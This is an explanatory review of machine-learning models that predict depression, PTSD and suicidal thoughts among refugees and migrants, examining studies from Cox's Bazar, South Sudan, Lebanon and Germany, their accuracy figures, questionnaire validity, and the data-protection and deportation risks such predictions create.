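# Predicting the Mental Health of Refugees and Undocumented Migrants: Consent, Surveillance and Data Protection

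## Predicting mental health from data about refugees and migrants

Depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) are common among people who have fled war or persecution, and most refugees live in countries with little mental health care. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to identify those affected using machine learning, in which software finds which facts tend to accompany a condition in past cases and applies the pattern to new people. The data may come from surveys, voice recordings, children's drawings or social media posts. Such a model can help direct scarce care to people who would otherwise go unnoticed. It also creates sensitive information about people whom a government may be able to detain or deport, so it matters a great deal who else can access it.

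An example comes from the camps around Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, home to Rohingya who fled persecution in Myanmar. *Global Trends* (2026), the annual statistical report of the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, puts the number of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh at about 1.2 million. *Concurrent risk profiling of depressive and post-traumatic stress symptoms among war-displaced adults* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Saadat and colleagues, August 2026) describes a model that identifies people who are probably depressed from the kind of information aid agencies already collect, on food, safety, housing and access to a clinic. The model does not use questions about mood or sleep.

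Interviewers collected the data during household visits in 2019. The researchers used 17 facts from the interviews about each of 4,598 people in the camps, including age, signs of food shortage, experience of crime, minutes to the nearest health facility and whether the dwelling had electricity. Two of the 17 concern past traumatic events and one is the person's own rating of their health, so the list covers more than an ordinary food survey would, but none concerns a symptom of depression. The data set is public and contains no names, and the researchers needed no further ethical approval to use it this way.

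A model also needs examples with known answers. The same survey included the PHQ-9, a questionnaire of nine questions about symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 to 3, and the researchers labelled everyone who scored 10 or more as having elevated symptoms. Building the model therefore required asking people about their symptoms, although using it later does not. The label is based on a screening score, not a diagnosis. Clinicians who interviewed the same people would probably find fewer cases, because the designers of such questionnaires set the cut-offs to miss few people. Nobody has formally validated the PHQ-9 in the Rohingya language. Training the model treats any errors in the labels as correct answers.

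The simplest form of training adjusts the weight of each of the 17 facts until their weighted sum separates the labelled people from the rest as well as possible. Researchers then test the result on people they left out of the training, since a model can do well on familiar cases just by memorising them. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues kept members of the same household together when they split the data, because relatives' scores resemble each other and a model trained on a wife's answers would have an advantage in predicting her husband's score.

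For each new person, the trained model returns a number between 0 and 1. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which a person is flagged. The model also does not determine the response to a flag, so somebody has to decide how to act on it, for instance by sending a health worker with the PHQ-9 or offering counselling.

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs 17 facts about a person, while the PHQ-9 has only nine questions. They reply that agencies may already hold these facts from monitoring food supplies or assessing protection needs, and could use the model to decide where to administer the questionnaire. This is reasonable, but it creates a data protection problem because the model saves work by reusing answers that people gave for other purposes.

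In this literature, "prediction" can mean estimating a person's present condition as well as forecasting a future one. The Cox's Bazar model estimates who has symptoms now, because the 17 facts and the PHQ-9 score come from the same round of interviews. For the same reason, it cannot show whether hunger brings on depression or depressed people find it harder to get food. To forecast symptoms, researchers would have to interview the same people again six or twelve months later, which Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues list as a next step. The difference matters to the person flagged, because a health worker can check an estimate of current symptoms the next morning by asking the nine PHQ-9 questions, but someone may act on a forecast before its date has passed and anyone can check it.

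A model can also be used without singling anyone out. For example, the researchers propose ranking blocks of the camp by predicted burden and sending screening teams to the worst-off blocks first. An agency can do this without names, and errors about individuals partly cancel out in a block's average. Flagging individuals requires linking each prediction to a name or a shelter, and each error then affects a particular person. The same model can do both, so nothing in the software prevents an agency that has promised only to rank areas from flagging individuals as well.

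### Measures of accuracy

Studies most prominently report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen affected person above a randomly chosen unaffected one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The Cox's Bazar model reached 0.82 for depression. Because the AUC does not depend on any threshold, it is useful for comparing models, but it provides little information about what happens to people once someone picks a threshold.

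The PTSD model from the same study is a better example of this, because probable PTSD was rare in the sample, at 5.9%. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model's sensitivity, the share of affected people it flags, was 0.716. Its specificity, the share of unaffected people it leaves unflagged, was 0.779. Among 1,000 such people, 59 would be affected, and the model would flag 42 of them and miss 17. It would also flag 208 of the 941 unaffected people. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are affected, would therefore be 42 out of 250, or 17%.

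Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. At 0.5, a common default, the model would find about 4 of the 59 affected people, which Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues call "clinically useless". They also report a threshold chosen on the assumption that a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm. It finds 57 of the 59 but also flags about 629 unaffected people. If each missed case counts as five points and each false alarm as one, this threshold scores 639, which is worse than the balanced threshold (293) or flagging nobody (295). The researchers may have weighed error rates instead of numbers of people. With a condition this rare, the model hardly improves on flagging nobody unless a missed case is considerably worse than five false alarms, and statistics can't settle how much worse it is.

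Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Among people to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 30% probability, about 30% are affected. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, as the Cox's Bazar depression model was even after a correction. Ranking is enough for deciding which block to visit first, but Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues advise against basing decisions about individuals on the model's probabilities until someone has recalibrated it for the population in question.

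### The need for care

The scale of displacement explains much of the interest in prediction. UNHCR's *Figures at a glance* reports 118.2 million forcibly displaced people at the end of June 2026. About 69.4 million were still in their own countries, 41.7 million were refugees and 8.6 million were asylum seekers. (The parts add up to more than the total because some Palestine refugees in Gaza belong to two groups.) Low- and middle-income countries host 71% of refugees, and according to UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends*, 70% have been in exile for five years or more. Emergency teams that leave after a few months cannot meet needs that last for years.

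The rate of mental illness among refugees and migrants is much less certain than the usual headline figures suggest. *Human rights violations are associated with forcibly displaced population's mental health* (Sisenop, Chatarajupalli and colleagues, 2025) pooled 55 studies of 31,573 adults who had fled their countries and estimated that 38.2% had depression and 39.6% had PTSD. The PTSD average combines results as different as 5.1% among Cambodians in the United States and 87.7% among Congolese in Uganda. Estimates for children also vary widely. An earlier review, cited in *A systematic review of global mental health service utilisation in young refugees*, found that the middle half of PTSD estimates for young asylum seekers ranged from 19.0% to 52.7%.

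Estimates vary partly because researchers recruit from different places. Melkam, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Complex post-traumatic stress disorder in refugees, asylum seekers, and internally displaced people*, examined a form of PTSD that adds lasting trouble with emotions, self-image and relationships. Its prevalence averaged 10.6% in community samples and 55.2% in samples of people seeking treatment. It was markedly higher among asylum seekers than among refugees. In a few of the studies, hardships after arrival, such as legal insecurity and poverty, were more strongly associated with the added symptoms than with the core symptoms of PTSD, so a model may partly be detecting that a person's asylum claim is undecided.

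This spread directly affects prediction. If the PTSD model from Cox's Bazar kept its sensitivity and specificity in a population where 39.6% had PTSD, its positive predictive value would rise from 17% to 68%. A developer who tests a tool among patients at a trauma clinic can therefore report a higher predictive value than the tool will achieve in a camp.

Many refugees and migrants struggle to reach mental health services or to stay in treatment, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Refugee and migrant mental health* (2025). Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues cite a WHO estimate that more than three quarters of those who need mental health treatment in low- and middle-income countries do not get it. WHO's *World Refugee Day 2025* (2025) warned that falling humanitarian budgets were already leading to cuts in psychological support. A systematic review from Yonsei University in Seoul,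 *AI-Based Approaches to Refugee Mental Health Care* (2026), also cites a shortage of trained staff and language barriers as reasons for turning to AI. It found 23 studies, 15 of them on detection, prediction or classification. The reviewers left out research on people who had migrated voluntarily, so their count is weak evidence about models for undocumented migrants.

The shortage of counsellors is an argument for prediction only while some counsellors remain. A model may help an agency that has ten counsellors and cannot screen everyone to find the people who need them most. If the counsellors have gone, a longer list of probable cases helps nobody, and the agency could still lose the list or hand it over.

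### Legal status and risk

How much a leaked prediction can harm someone depends heavily on their legal status. A refugee, in the strict sense, is someone whom a state or UNHCR has recognised as needing protection from persecution or conflict. (UNHCR's 41.7 million is a wider count, which includes 7.2 million "other people in need of international protection".) The 1951 Refugee Convention and its 1967 Protocol give refugees rights, which states honour unevenly, and recognition improves access to health care (Matlin, Claron and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in migrant health*). An asylum seeker has applied for protection and is awaiting a decision, often under restrictions on housing, movement, work and services. An undocumented migrant has no legal permission to stay and is usually entitled to public health care only in an emergency.

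If a model flags a recognised refugee as probably having PTSD and the result gets out, the likely harms are those any patient might fear, such as stigma or trouble with an employer. For an asylum seeker, the prediction could affect an open case. Signs of trauma might support an account of torture, or an official might use them to cast doubt on the applicant's memory. For an undocumented migrant, the content of the prediction may hardly matter, because the mere existence of a file with a name, an address and perhaps the date of the next appointment can lead to deportation. Matlin and colleagues also see a higher risk of detention and deportation for people with irregular or pending status, whether health professionals, researchers, humanitarian agencies or border authorities use the AI.

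These categories are less stable than their definitions suggest. The Migration Policy Institute, in *Following Years of High Border Arrivals*, estimates that 15.8 million undocumented migrants lived in the United States in mid-2024. (The Center for Migration Studies estimates 14.6 million, according to News From The States.) The institute's figure includes people with a pending asylum claim or some form of temporary protection, who made up as much as 40% of the total. Many have since lost that protection because the Trump administration ended several of the programmes. Someone who had permission to stay when they filled in a clinic's questionnaire in 2024 may have none today, while the clinic still holds their answers.

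The numbers are smaller in Europe, where MIrreM (2024), a research project on irregular migration, estimated that 2.6 to 3.2 million undocumented people lived in 12 countries between 2016 and 2023. People whose asylum claims succeed there can receive different legal statuses. EU countries granted protection to 361,325 asylum seekers in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in the news summary *UNHCR reports 129.4 million displaced and stateless people, down from 129.9*. Of these, 51.0% received refugee status, and the rest received humanitarian status or another form of protection. The Rohingya fit these legal categories worst, because UNHCR counts them as refugees but Bangladesh has not signed the Refugee Convention and accepts no legal duty to protect them.

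### Records, predictions and decisions

A health record contains what a person told someone or what a clinician observed, such as PHQ-9 answers or a therapist's notes. The person was present when it was made and usually knows it exists. A prediction is a model's estimate. It can be about someone who has never spoken to a health worker and who cannot refuse it because they do not know about it. Anyone with the trained model and the survey facts it needs can produce the estimate without seeing any PHQ-9 answers. Matlin and colleagues point out that AI can also re-link data that were anonymised or spread over several databases, so removing names helps less than one might hope. In an immigration decision, the state grants or refuses someone protection, detains them or deports them.

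Predicting migrants' mental health, reading their mental health records and using health data to locate them can each occur without the others. An official can read a therapist's notes with no model involved, or take only the address from a hospital file and leave the diagnosis unread. A model can guide counsellors for years without any immigration authority knowing about it. Discussions of the subject tend to conflate these practices, but evidence about one is not evidence about the others. A high AUC in a refugee camp does not show that any government predicts the mental health of migrants. Nor is prediction shown to be inaccurate or useless to a clinic because a hospital passes addresses to the police.

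A safeguard against one privacy risk does not protect people from another. Locking a clinic's files does not stop anyone from inferring depression from food and housing data that the clinic never held. A rule that forbids officials to weigh health information in an asylum decision does not protect a migrant whom officers have already found through their address.

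## Prediction studies based on surveys

Most research on how well a person's mental state can be inferred from facts about food, housing or money relies on surveys. Of the 15 prediction studies reviewed in *AI-Based Approaches to Refugee Mental Health Care*, 12 used survey answers, and nine of those used no other kind of data. The remaining three used drawings, interview transcripts or body signals. More than half of all the studies in the review appeared in 2024 or 2025, so research teams have had little time to test one another's models.

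The reviewers name small samples as a main weakness of the prediction studies. They also conclude that researchers have concentrated on building models and done much less to use them in care or evaluate the results. Nine of the 11 studies they scored with a general checklist met at least 80% of its criteria, but that checklist covers everything from interview research to randomised trials and has no questions specifically about prediction models. The reviewers left six of the 15 prediction studies unrated because no accepted checklist exists for work that mainly builds a system.

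*Machine learning algorithms for predicting PTSD* (Vali, Motahari Nezhad and colleagues, 2025) used PROBAST, a checklist for prediction models, to assess 23 studies of varied groups, including soldiers and survivors of natural disasters. It rated 48% of the studies at high risk of bias and the rest as unclear. The average AUC was 0.745 after military incidents and 0.861 after sexual or physical trauma. Bias in such studies usually makes a model look better than it is, so these averages are probably too high.

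### The Cox's Bazar models

The study of Rohingya refugees in Cox's Bazar came out after the review's last search, in June 2026. It included 4,598 people, so it avoids the field's most common weakness, a small sample. The data come from the Cox's Bazar Panel Survey, which the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action ran with partners including Yale University and the World Bank. Interviewers spoke to two randomly chosen people aged 15 or over in each household, so some of the people the study calls "adults" may be as young as 15.

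Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues compared three models. Logistic regression, described earlier, uses a weighted sum of facts. Elastic net is a variant that shrinks the weights of less useful facts, often to zero. XGBoost builds a few hundred small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. This lets it pick up combinations, such as hunger mattering more at some ages than at others. The researchers split the sample into five parts and tested each model on the part left out of its training.

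For depression, XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.819 and the other two models reached 0.809, which means XGBoost ranked one more pair in 100 correctly. The study concludes that the simplest model is good enough for humanitarian work, and I see no reason in its data to doubt that.

This also matters for data protection, because a logistic regression with 17 weights and a constant is simple enough that anyone who obtains the survey answers can reproduce the predictions in a spreadsheet.

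The strongest predictor of depression was people's rating of their own health, followed by food insecurity, age, the number of traumatic events and experience of crime or conflict. Depressed people tend to rate their health as worse, so this rating is close to a symptom question. The researchers recommend the version of the model without it, which has an AUC of 0.782, as the conservative benchmark.

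This weakens their reply to the "triage paradox", their name for the model needing more answers than the PHQ-9 has questions. An agency that monitors food supplies probably does know who is short of food and who has work, but its files are unlikely to include a count of traumatic events or a health rating. Leaving out the trauma questions lowers the AUC to 0.794. A model limited to things that aid programmes could change, such as food, safety, jobs and access to care, has an AUC of only 0.714. The researchers do not report a model without both trauma and self-rated health, but its AUC would probably fall between 0.714 and 0.782. To do better, an agency would have to ask more intimate questions than food distribution requires, or combine files from several programmes. A later section discusses whether people who answered questions to get food have agreed to either.

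### Checking the reported figures

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues claim that health workers could administer the PHQ-9 only to the third of the camp with the highest predicted risk. They report elevated depressive symptoms in 0.8% of people in the lowest third, 7.0% in the middle third and 62.1% in the highest. They also report that screening the highest third would find 72% of all cases, with two people screened for each case found.

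These figures cannot all come from the same predictions. If 62.1% of the highest third had elevated symptoms, that third would contain about 89% of all cases, and health workers would find one case for every 1.6 people they screened. If it contained 72% of cases instead, about half of the people in it would have elevated symptoms, which matches the figure of two people screened per case.

The three prevalence figures also imply a better model than the test results show. They correspond to an AUC of about 0.88 even if the model ranks people within each third at random, and a higher one if it ranks them better than that. The model's AUC on people it had not seen was 0.819. The researchers most likely formed the thirds with a model already trained on the same people, and took the 72% from a test on people it had not seen. They do not state which data they used, so 72% is the safer figure until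 someone checks their published code.

Even so, the model would be useful to a team that cannot screen everyone. Among 1,000 people in the camps, about 237 have elevated depressive symptoms. Screening the 340 people with the highest predicted risk would find about 171 of them, compared with about 81 if the team screened 340 people at random. However, the predictions would also give the team a reason not to visit the households of the other 66.

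Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues report a calibration slope of 0.11, which rose to 0.21 after a standard correction called Platt scaling. A calibration slope compares the spread of the predicted risks with the spread of the real ones. The ideal is 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme, so high risks are overestimated and low risks underestimated. The paper describes the model as under-confident, although a slope this low would normally mean severe overconfidence.

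Neither description fits the other results. With a slope of 0.11, most predictions would lie close to 0 or 1, and many would be badly wrong. Yet the average squared error of the predictions was 0.139, clearly better than the 0.181 from assigning everybody the average risk. Platt scaling also adjusts the slope directly, so the slope should have ended up close to 1. The researchers may have miscalculated the slopes or reported some other quantity under that name. Readers therefore can't tell how well calibrated the model is, which is a further reason to follow the researchers' advice against using its probabilities for decisions about individuals.

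### Finding PTSD

At the balanced threshold, the PTSD model flags 250 of every 1,000 people, and 42 of those flags are correct. A health worker would have to interview six flagged people to find one case, compared with 17 people chosen at random. At the threshold that gives missed cases more weight (sensitivity 0.959, specificity 0.332), the model flags 686 people per 1,000, and only 57 of those flags (8%) are correct. Finding one case then takes 12 interviews, so most of the benefit over random selection is lost.

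A better comparison for the PTSD model is the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues found that 86% of people with probable PTSD scored above the PHQ-9 cut-off. Among 1,000 people, 237 would score above it, including about 51 of the 59 with probable PTSD. The PHQ-9 therefore picks out fewer people than the PTSD model and finds more of the PTSD cases. PTSD and depression scores overlap partly because both questionnaires ask about problems such as poor sleep, and interviewers administered them in the same survey. Still, an agency that can ask everyone these nine questions has little use for this PTSD model.

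### Other populations

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues tested whether the depression model works in new places by setting aside 39 of the 195 survey areas in the camps and training it on the rest. The AUC in those 39 areas was 0.814, almost the same as before, which shows that the model had not just memorised the areas it was trained on. The result is only weak evidence about other settings, because all the areas had the same kind of residents and were surveyed with the same questionnaire in the same year.

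The researchers then tried the model on 4,486 people in the Bangladeshi host community, where the AUC fell to 0.698. The share of pairs that the model ranked wrongly rose from about 19% to 30%. Symptoms were more common in the host sample, where 30.1% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, compared with 23.7% in the camps. The researchers attribute the drop in AUC to real differences between the populations, such as displacement history, economic circumstances and services.

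The camps have also changed since the survey, which took place before the COVID-19 pandemic, several camp fires and the relocation of some refugees to the island of Bhasan Char. Nobody has tested the model on later data, so its accuracy in the camps today is unknown.

Refugees and their neighbours looked more alike in South Sudan. Im and Abdulrahim (2026), in *Structural determinants of depressive symptoms among refugees and host communities*, found no difference in average PHQ-9 scores between 2,066 refugees and 989 local people. Self-rated health was again the strongest predictor, ahead of violence in the community and perceived poverty. Similar factors therefore seem to accompany depression in different crises, even if the weights for one population do not suit another.

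Im and Abdulrahim predicted the PHQ-9 score itself rather than whether it passed a cut-off. Their best model explained about a quarter of the variation in scores, compared with 37% in the equivalent test in Cox's Bazar. Its typical error was 4.5 points on a 27-point scale, and the scores had a standard deviation of 5.0. Someone with a predicted score of 8 could easily have a true score of 4 or 12, on either side of the usual cut-off of 10. Such predictions may be good enough for comparing districts, but they are a poor basis for deciding whom to see.

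The survey also shows that such data can be closely tied to official records. UNHCR conducted it with the World Bank and South Sudan's National Bureau of Statistics, and in the south of the country the team drew its sample from proGres, UNHCR's registration database.

*Predicting depressive and anxiety symptoms among Lebanese and Syrian adults* (Shamas, Ragi and colleagues, 2026) presents separate models for the two nationalities. The researchers surveyed 1,986 adults by telephone in poor areas of Sin-El-Fil, a suburb of Beirut. Depressive symptoms affected 25.3% of the Lebanese and 43.9% of the Syrians. The model for the Lebanese had an AUC of 0.81 and a calibration slope of 1.06, close to the ideal of 1, but the researchers appear to have measured both on the same people whose data they used to build the model.

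The Syrian model included whether the person had a legal residency permit, a predictor with no equivalent for the Lebanese. Among Syrians without a permit, 47.1% had depressive symptoms, compared with 30.3% of those with one. About four fifths of the Syrians had no permit. Permit status is therefore useful for prediction, though the difference does not prove that lacking a permit makes people depressed. It is also the fact that could do a Syrian in Lebanon the most harm if the authorities obtained the file. An agency running this model would have to keep a list of who is in the country without permission.

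### Suicidal thoughts in young refugees

In *Prevalence and risk factors of suicidal ideation amongst unaccompanied young refugees*, Keller, Eglinsky and colleagues (2025) did test their models on data from a separate project. They trained four models on data from 623 young people in German child welfare facilities and tested them on data from 94 others, collected through an online screening platform. The inputs included age, asylum status, contact with family, past suicide attempts and whether the person scored above the cut-offs for depression and post-traumatic stress.

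All four models found six of the seven young people in the test group who had recently had suicidal thoughts, a sensitivity of 86%. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 97%. The two best models each also flagged about 14 of the 87 young people without such thoughts, so six of each model's roughly 20 flags were correct. Their accuracy, the share of all 94 people they classified correctly, was 84%. A rule that flagged nobody would have been 93% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of performance when a condition is uncommon.

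A past suicide attempt was the most important predictor in every model, but the training data on past attempts were flawed. Interviewers asked about them only if a young person had already reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. A recorded attempt therefore meant that the person had already screened positive for suicidal thoughts, which the models were being trained to predict. Keller and colleagues advise caution about this predictor. They add that the models also performed well in the test group, but seven cases are too few to resolve the concern.

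The triage paradox is worse here than in Cox's Bazar. The models need the results of a trauma questionnaire and of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire whose last question already covers thoughts of death or self-harm. Anyone who has collected this data could have asked directly about suicidal thoughts with one or two more questions.

*AI-Based Approaches to Refugee Mental Health Care* describes two further survey studies from 2025. Figueiredo and Ndiaye predicted PTSD among adult Ukrainian refugees in Portugal. They argue that people should keep the final say over decisions and that practitioners need training to interpret such models. The reviewers count this study among those with small samples. Bashar and colleagues classified Rohingya adults in Bangladesh as having PTSD, depression, anxiety or insomnia. Their study is one of the six that the reviewers did not rate. It concerns the same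 population as the Cox's Bazar study, so an obvious next step would be to test each team's model on the other's data.

### What the questionnaires measure

All these models learn from questionnaire scores, so they can be no better than the questionnaires. To validate a translated questionnaire, researchers compare people's scores with the findings of clinicians who interview them in their own language, then choose a cut-off that separates those with the disorder from those without it. The PHQ-9 has been validated this way in Arabic, according to Shamas and colleagues, but not in Rohingya.

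Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues list "validated instruments" among the strengths of their study, citing a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83 for the PHQ-9. Alpha measures whether people who score high on one question also tend to score high on the others. It doesn't show that the questions measure depression, since nine questions about hunger could also produce a high alpha.

Translation can change the meaning of a survey question. Figueiredo and Hefter (2025), in *PTSD assessment in Ukrainian refugees using the PCL-5*, examined two Ukrainian versions and one Russian version of the PCL-5, a widely used 20-question PTSD questionnaire. They translated each version back into English and compared it with the original. None of the 20 questions fully matched the original in all three versions. In the Russian version, a question about activities became one about a job. A question about being jumpy or easily startled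 became one about constant tension in one translation and about anxiety in the others. The Russian version also referred to "experienced stress" instead of a stressful experience, so a respondent might think of years of money worries instead of a single traumatic event.

This comparison of wording does not show how many Ukrainians would receive a wrong result, which would require clinical interviews. Figueiredo and Hefter summarise studies that did compare PCL-5 scores with a diagnosis, and the best cut-off varied widely. It was 34 among injured patients in the United States and 45 among psychiatric outpatients in Canada. Among displaced people in Kurdistan, researchers used a cut-off of 23 on an Arabic and Kurdish version, which gave a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 70%.

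Suppose a developer used the Kurdistan questionnaire to label 1,000 people, of whom 200 had PTSD. It would correctly label 164 of the 200, but it would label 240 of the other 800 as having PTSD too. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would have an AUC of 1, but about six in ten of the people it flagged would not have PTSD. None of the accuracy figures in this section can show this problem, because researchers calculate them against the same labels.

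Random errors in the labels mostly make a model look worse than it is. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn them. The PHQ-9 asks about tiredness and appetite, for example, and a person without enough food may report problems with both without being depressed. Food insecurity was the second strongest predictor of depression in Cox's Bazar. That link may partly reflect despair about hunger and partly the physical symptoms of hunger, and the survey can't separate the two. A team that followed the model's flags could offer counselling to people who mainly need food.

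There is little evidence on whether a PHQ-9 score means the same thing in different refugee languages. Researchers check this by testing for measurement invariance, which is whether equally ill people in two groups give the same answers. The prediction studies described here generally assume that they do. The South Sudan sample combined people from Sudan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia and South Sudan. Im and Abdulrahim note that people in South Sudan often describe distress as "overthinking", and that other researchers have validated a 24-question scale based on such local expressions. The PHQ-9 may miss people who would recognise themselves in those questions.

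This also makes it harder to explain why the Cox's Bazar model failed in the host community. The factors associated with depression may differ between Rohingya and Bangladeshis, or the two groups may understand the questions about symptoms differently. Either could lower the AUC, and only clinical interviews in both groups could show which did. A systematic review by Figueiredo et al. (2026) recommends assessing PTSD in refugees with a combination of validated questionnaires, interviews by clinicians and culturally adapted measures. A model trained on a single questionnaire lacks two of these three.

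### Whether predictions improve health

None of the trials in the review or the other survey studies described here tests whether acting on a prediction improves health. The closest is Better Care, the randomised trial in Germany from which Keller and colleagues took their training data. It compares usual care with stepped care, in which treatment intensity depends on symptom severity. Its results will show whether stepped care helps unaccompanied young refugees, but not whether using a model helps them, because the trial does not use the model to decide who gets treatment.

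A prediction can improve health only if someone then visits the flagged person and confirms the problem, and an effective treatment is available. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues suggest Problem Management Plus, a five-session psychological programme, for people with moderate symptoms. Where treatment is scarce, an agency would want to reach the worst affected first, but the Cox's Bazar model predicts who scores 10 or more, not who is most severely ill or would benefit most from treatment.

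Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues call for research that compares screening guided by a model with screening everyone, including the costs. A trial could divide camp blocks at random between the two approaches, give both the same number of health workers and compare people's symptoms six months later. A third group of blocks could test a simpler rule, such as starting with the households with the least food, since a model that does no better than this rule doesn't justify the extra data it needs. The researchers would also have to follow up people wrongly flagged by the model and people with real symptoms whom no counsellor had time to see.

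## Prediction from speech, text, drawings and body signals

People who answer a survey know what they are being asked, but a model can also estimate distress from material that contains no questions about health, such as a voice recording, a child's drawing, a tweet or the electrical activity of the brain. Software first turns the material into numbers. For a voice, these might be its pitch, its loudness and the length of the pauses, and for a drawing, the number of colours or the length of the lines. The model then learns from these numbers much as it does from survey answers, and the labels usually still come from a questionnaire.

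Some researchers see the lack of questions as an advantage. In *Automated Diagnosis and Screening of PTSD*, the research group ROC HCI, which has studied Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, writes that the usual tools are hard to use partly because of stigma around disclosing traumatic experiences. Drawing avoids this problem because the person does not have to disclose anything. But a woman who does not want to talk about an assault can refuse to answer a question about it, and she loses that choice with a drawing because she cannot know which lines to leave out.

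People have even less reason to think of their health when they write to friends. In *Smartphone language features may help identify adverse post-traumatic neuropsychiatric sequelae*, Vizer, Pierce and colleagues examined whether the language people use on their phones in daily life is associated with post-traumatic symptoms. Researchers normally tell participants about such an analysis, but people who post publicly get no such warning.

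The evidence on refugees is thin and mostly old for this field. *AI-Based Approaches to Refugee Mental Health Care* covers five prediction studies that used voices, drawings, body signals or interviews, published between 2021 and 2024. The reviewers rated the quality of only one.

### Voice recordings

TraM, a publicly funded German project that ran from 2019 to 2022, developed a smartphone app in Arabic to help young refugees recognise signs of trauma. The app was to use speech emotion recognition, in which a model infers feelings from the way someone speaks. According to the project's final report, *TraM* (Böhm-Fischer and Beyer, 2023), the researchers found no suitable public recordings of young Arabic speakers to use as training data, so they recruited people aged 14 to 22 who had fled to Germany after 2014. All participants, or their parents or guardians, gave written consent.

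Each participant spent about 90 seconds describing each of twelve pictures in Arabic. The researchers had chosen three pictures to make people happy, three to make them sad, three to frighten them and three to leave them unmoved. Participants then talked about times when they had felt happy, sad or afraid, and told a story about a neutral event after each one. The PTSD labels came from a separate 22-item questionnaire about traumatic stress.

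The researchers counted anyone who scored at least 3 out of 13 on a converted scale as showing signs of PTSD. Mild signs start at 3 on this scale and severe signs at 10. A low cut-off makes sense for a self-test that only suggests getting help, but it also means that even a correct positive result often indicates a mild problem.

Two choices made the training data less representative of the app's intended users. Participants recorded their voices in Arabic but answered the questionnaire in German, so they needed reasonable German, which many new arrivals lack. The researchers also excluded anyone diagnosed with depression, because it often accompanies PTSD and might affect the recordings. However, many of the traumatised teenagers using the app will have both conditions, which also overlapped heavily in the Cox's Bazar survey.

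*Screen me, Smartphone!* (Mühl, Horstmann and colleagues, 2021) reports poor data quality and uncertain classifications, and depression remained a possible confounder. The pandemic had forced the team to collect the recordings remotely instead of in a laboratory, which may have contributed to these problems. The researchers concluded that the tool should provide only an initial check, which might encourage young refugees to seek help.

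The app's design is more promising than its predictions. The analysis was meant to run on the user's phone as an anonymous test, so no agency would need to hold the recordings or the results. The app would put a young person in touch with a support service only if they wanted it to.

The original plan was for the phone to analyse video for behaviour and vital signs while the user played through an interactive scenario. Without a clear explanation, a teenager could easily mistake this for a game. Böhm-Fischer and Beyer mention an internal ethics report of almost 80 pages, which also covered "dual use", the risk that others will use a tool for purposes its makers did not intend.

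### Drawings

Psychologists have looked for signs of distress in children's drawings since at least the 1960s. In *Identifying Psychological Trauma among Syrian Refugee Children for Early Intervention*, Baird, Muz and colleagues (2020) tested some of these signs. Their main data set contains drawings by 1,249 Syrian refugee children aged 10 to 12 in Jordan, some in camps and some in towns. The children were asked to draw what they felt like. They also completed the GHQ-12, a 12-question screening questionnaire for general psychological distress, and roughly 30% showed signs of distress.

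The researchers coded each drawing for ten features that earlier studies had linked to anxiety, depression or PTSD. They then used lasso, a method related to the elastic net described earlier, to drop features that did not improve prediction, which left four. Children who drew political slogans or images were about 16 percentage points more likely to be distressed than other children, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and household wealth. The difference was 8 points for drawings in a single colour, 7 points for a lack of detail and 5 points for a poorly integrated background.

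These differences would not make a good screening test. Only 4.6% of the children, about 57, drew anything political, and by a rough calculation 25 of them were distressed. A health worker who visited only these 57 children would see about 32 who were not distressed and miss about 345 who were. Using all four features would find more of the distressed children, but the other three features, though more common, are weaker signs. Political content, the strongest sign, also raises a privacy problem, because a drawing with a political slogan may reveal a family's politics. For a refugee, that can be as dangerous as revealing a health record.

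The team also tried to predict children's exposure to violence, which it estimated from the number of deaths recorded in the family's home province before the family fled. For this it added a second data set of drawings by 1,231 children aged 5 to 12. Aggressive figures were associated with more exposure in both data sets, by 16 and 31 percentage points, and the researchers suggest that children who draw them may deserve early attention. But such figures appeared in only 1.8% and 0.8% of the drawings, so the finding depends on about 32 children. In one data set, children who drew symbols or memories of trauma had less exposure to violence, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

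Baird and colleagues call the drawings "noisy signals" and recommend using them for individual children only as one tool within a counselling relationship. The journal version with the same title (Baird, Panlilio and colleagues, 2022) presents the results as a proof of concept.

*Children's Drawings as a Triage Tool for the Assessment of Negative Emotionality* compared 464 drawings by refugee children and other children aged 5 to 9. In both groups, drawings that depicted a negative mood were more detailed and complex, whereas Baird and colleagues linked distress to a lack of detail. Both results can be true, because a child who draws a sad scene is not necessarily sad. A model that has only the drawing may mistake a sad scene for distress in the child.

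According to the review, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) also used machine learning to look for trauma in drawings, in their case by Rohingya children in Bangladesh and India. *Leveraging Free-Hand Sketches for Potential Screening of PTSD*, from ROC HCI, covers 44 Rohingya refugees, 35 slum dwellers and 85 engineering students. Software counted the corners and strokes in each sketch and measured the average stroke length. Models that combined these numbers with the sketch's theme and the person's gender and group were right in 82.9% to 87.9% of cases.

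Including the students makes this result hard to interpret. If PTSD was much more common among the refugees, a model could do well by learning who was a refugee and largely ignoring the sketches. For the refugees alone, the researchers added brain recordings and report an accuracy of 99.29%. This cannot be the share of the 44 people classified correctly in a single test, because one mistake would lower it to 97.7%. The figure may be an average of several tests, or the researchers may have counted several recordings from each person, in which case the model might have done well partly by recognising people it had seen in training. Either way, 44 people are too few to support such a precise figure.

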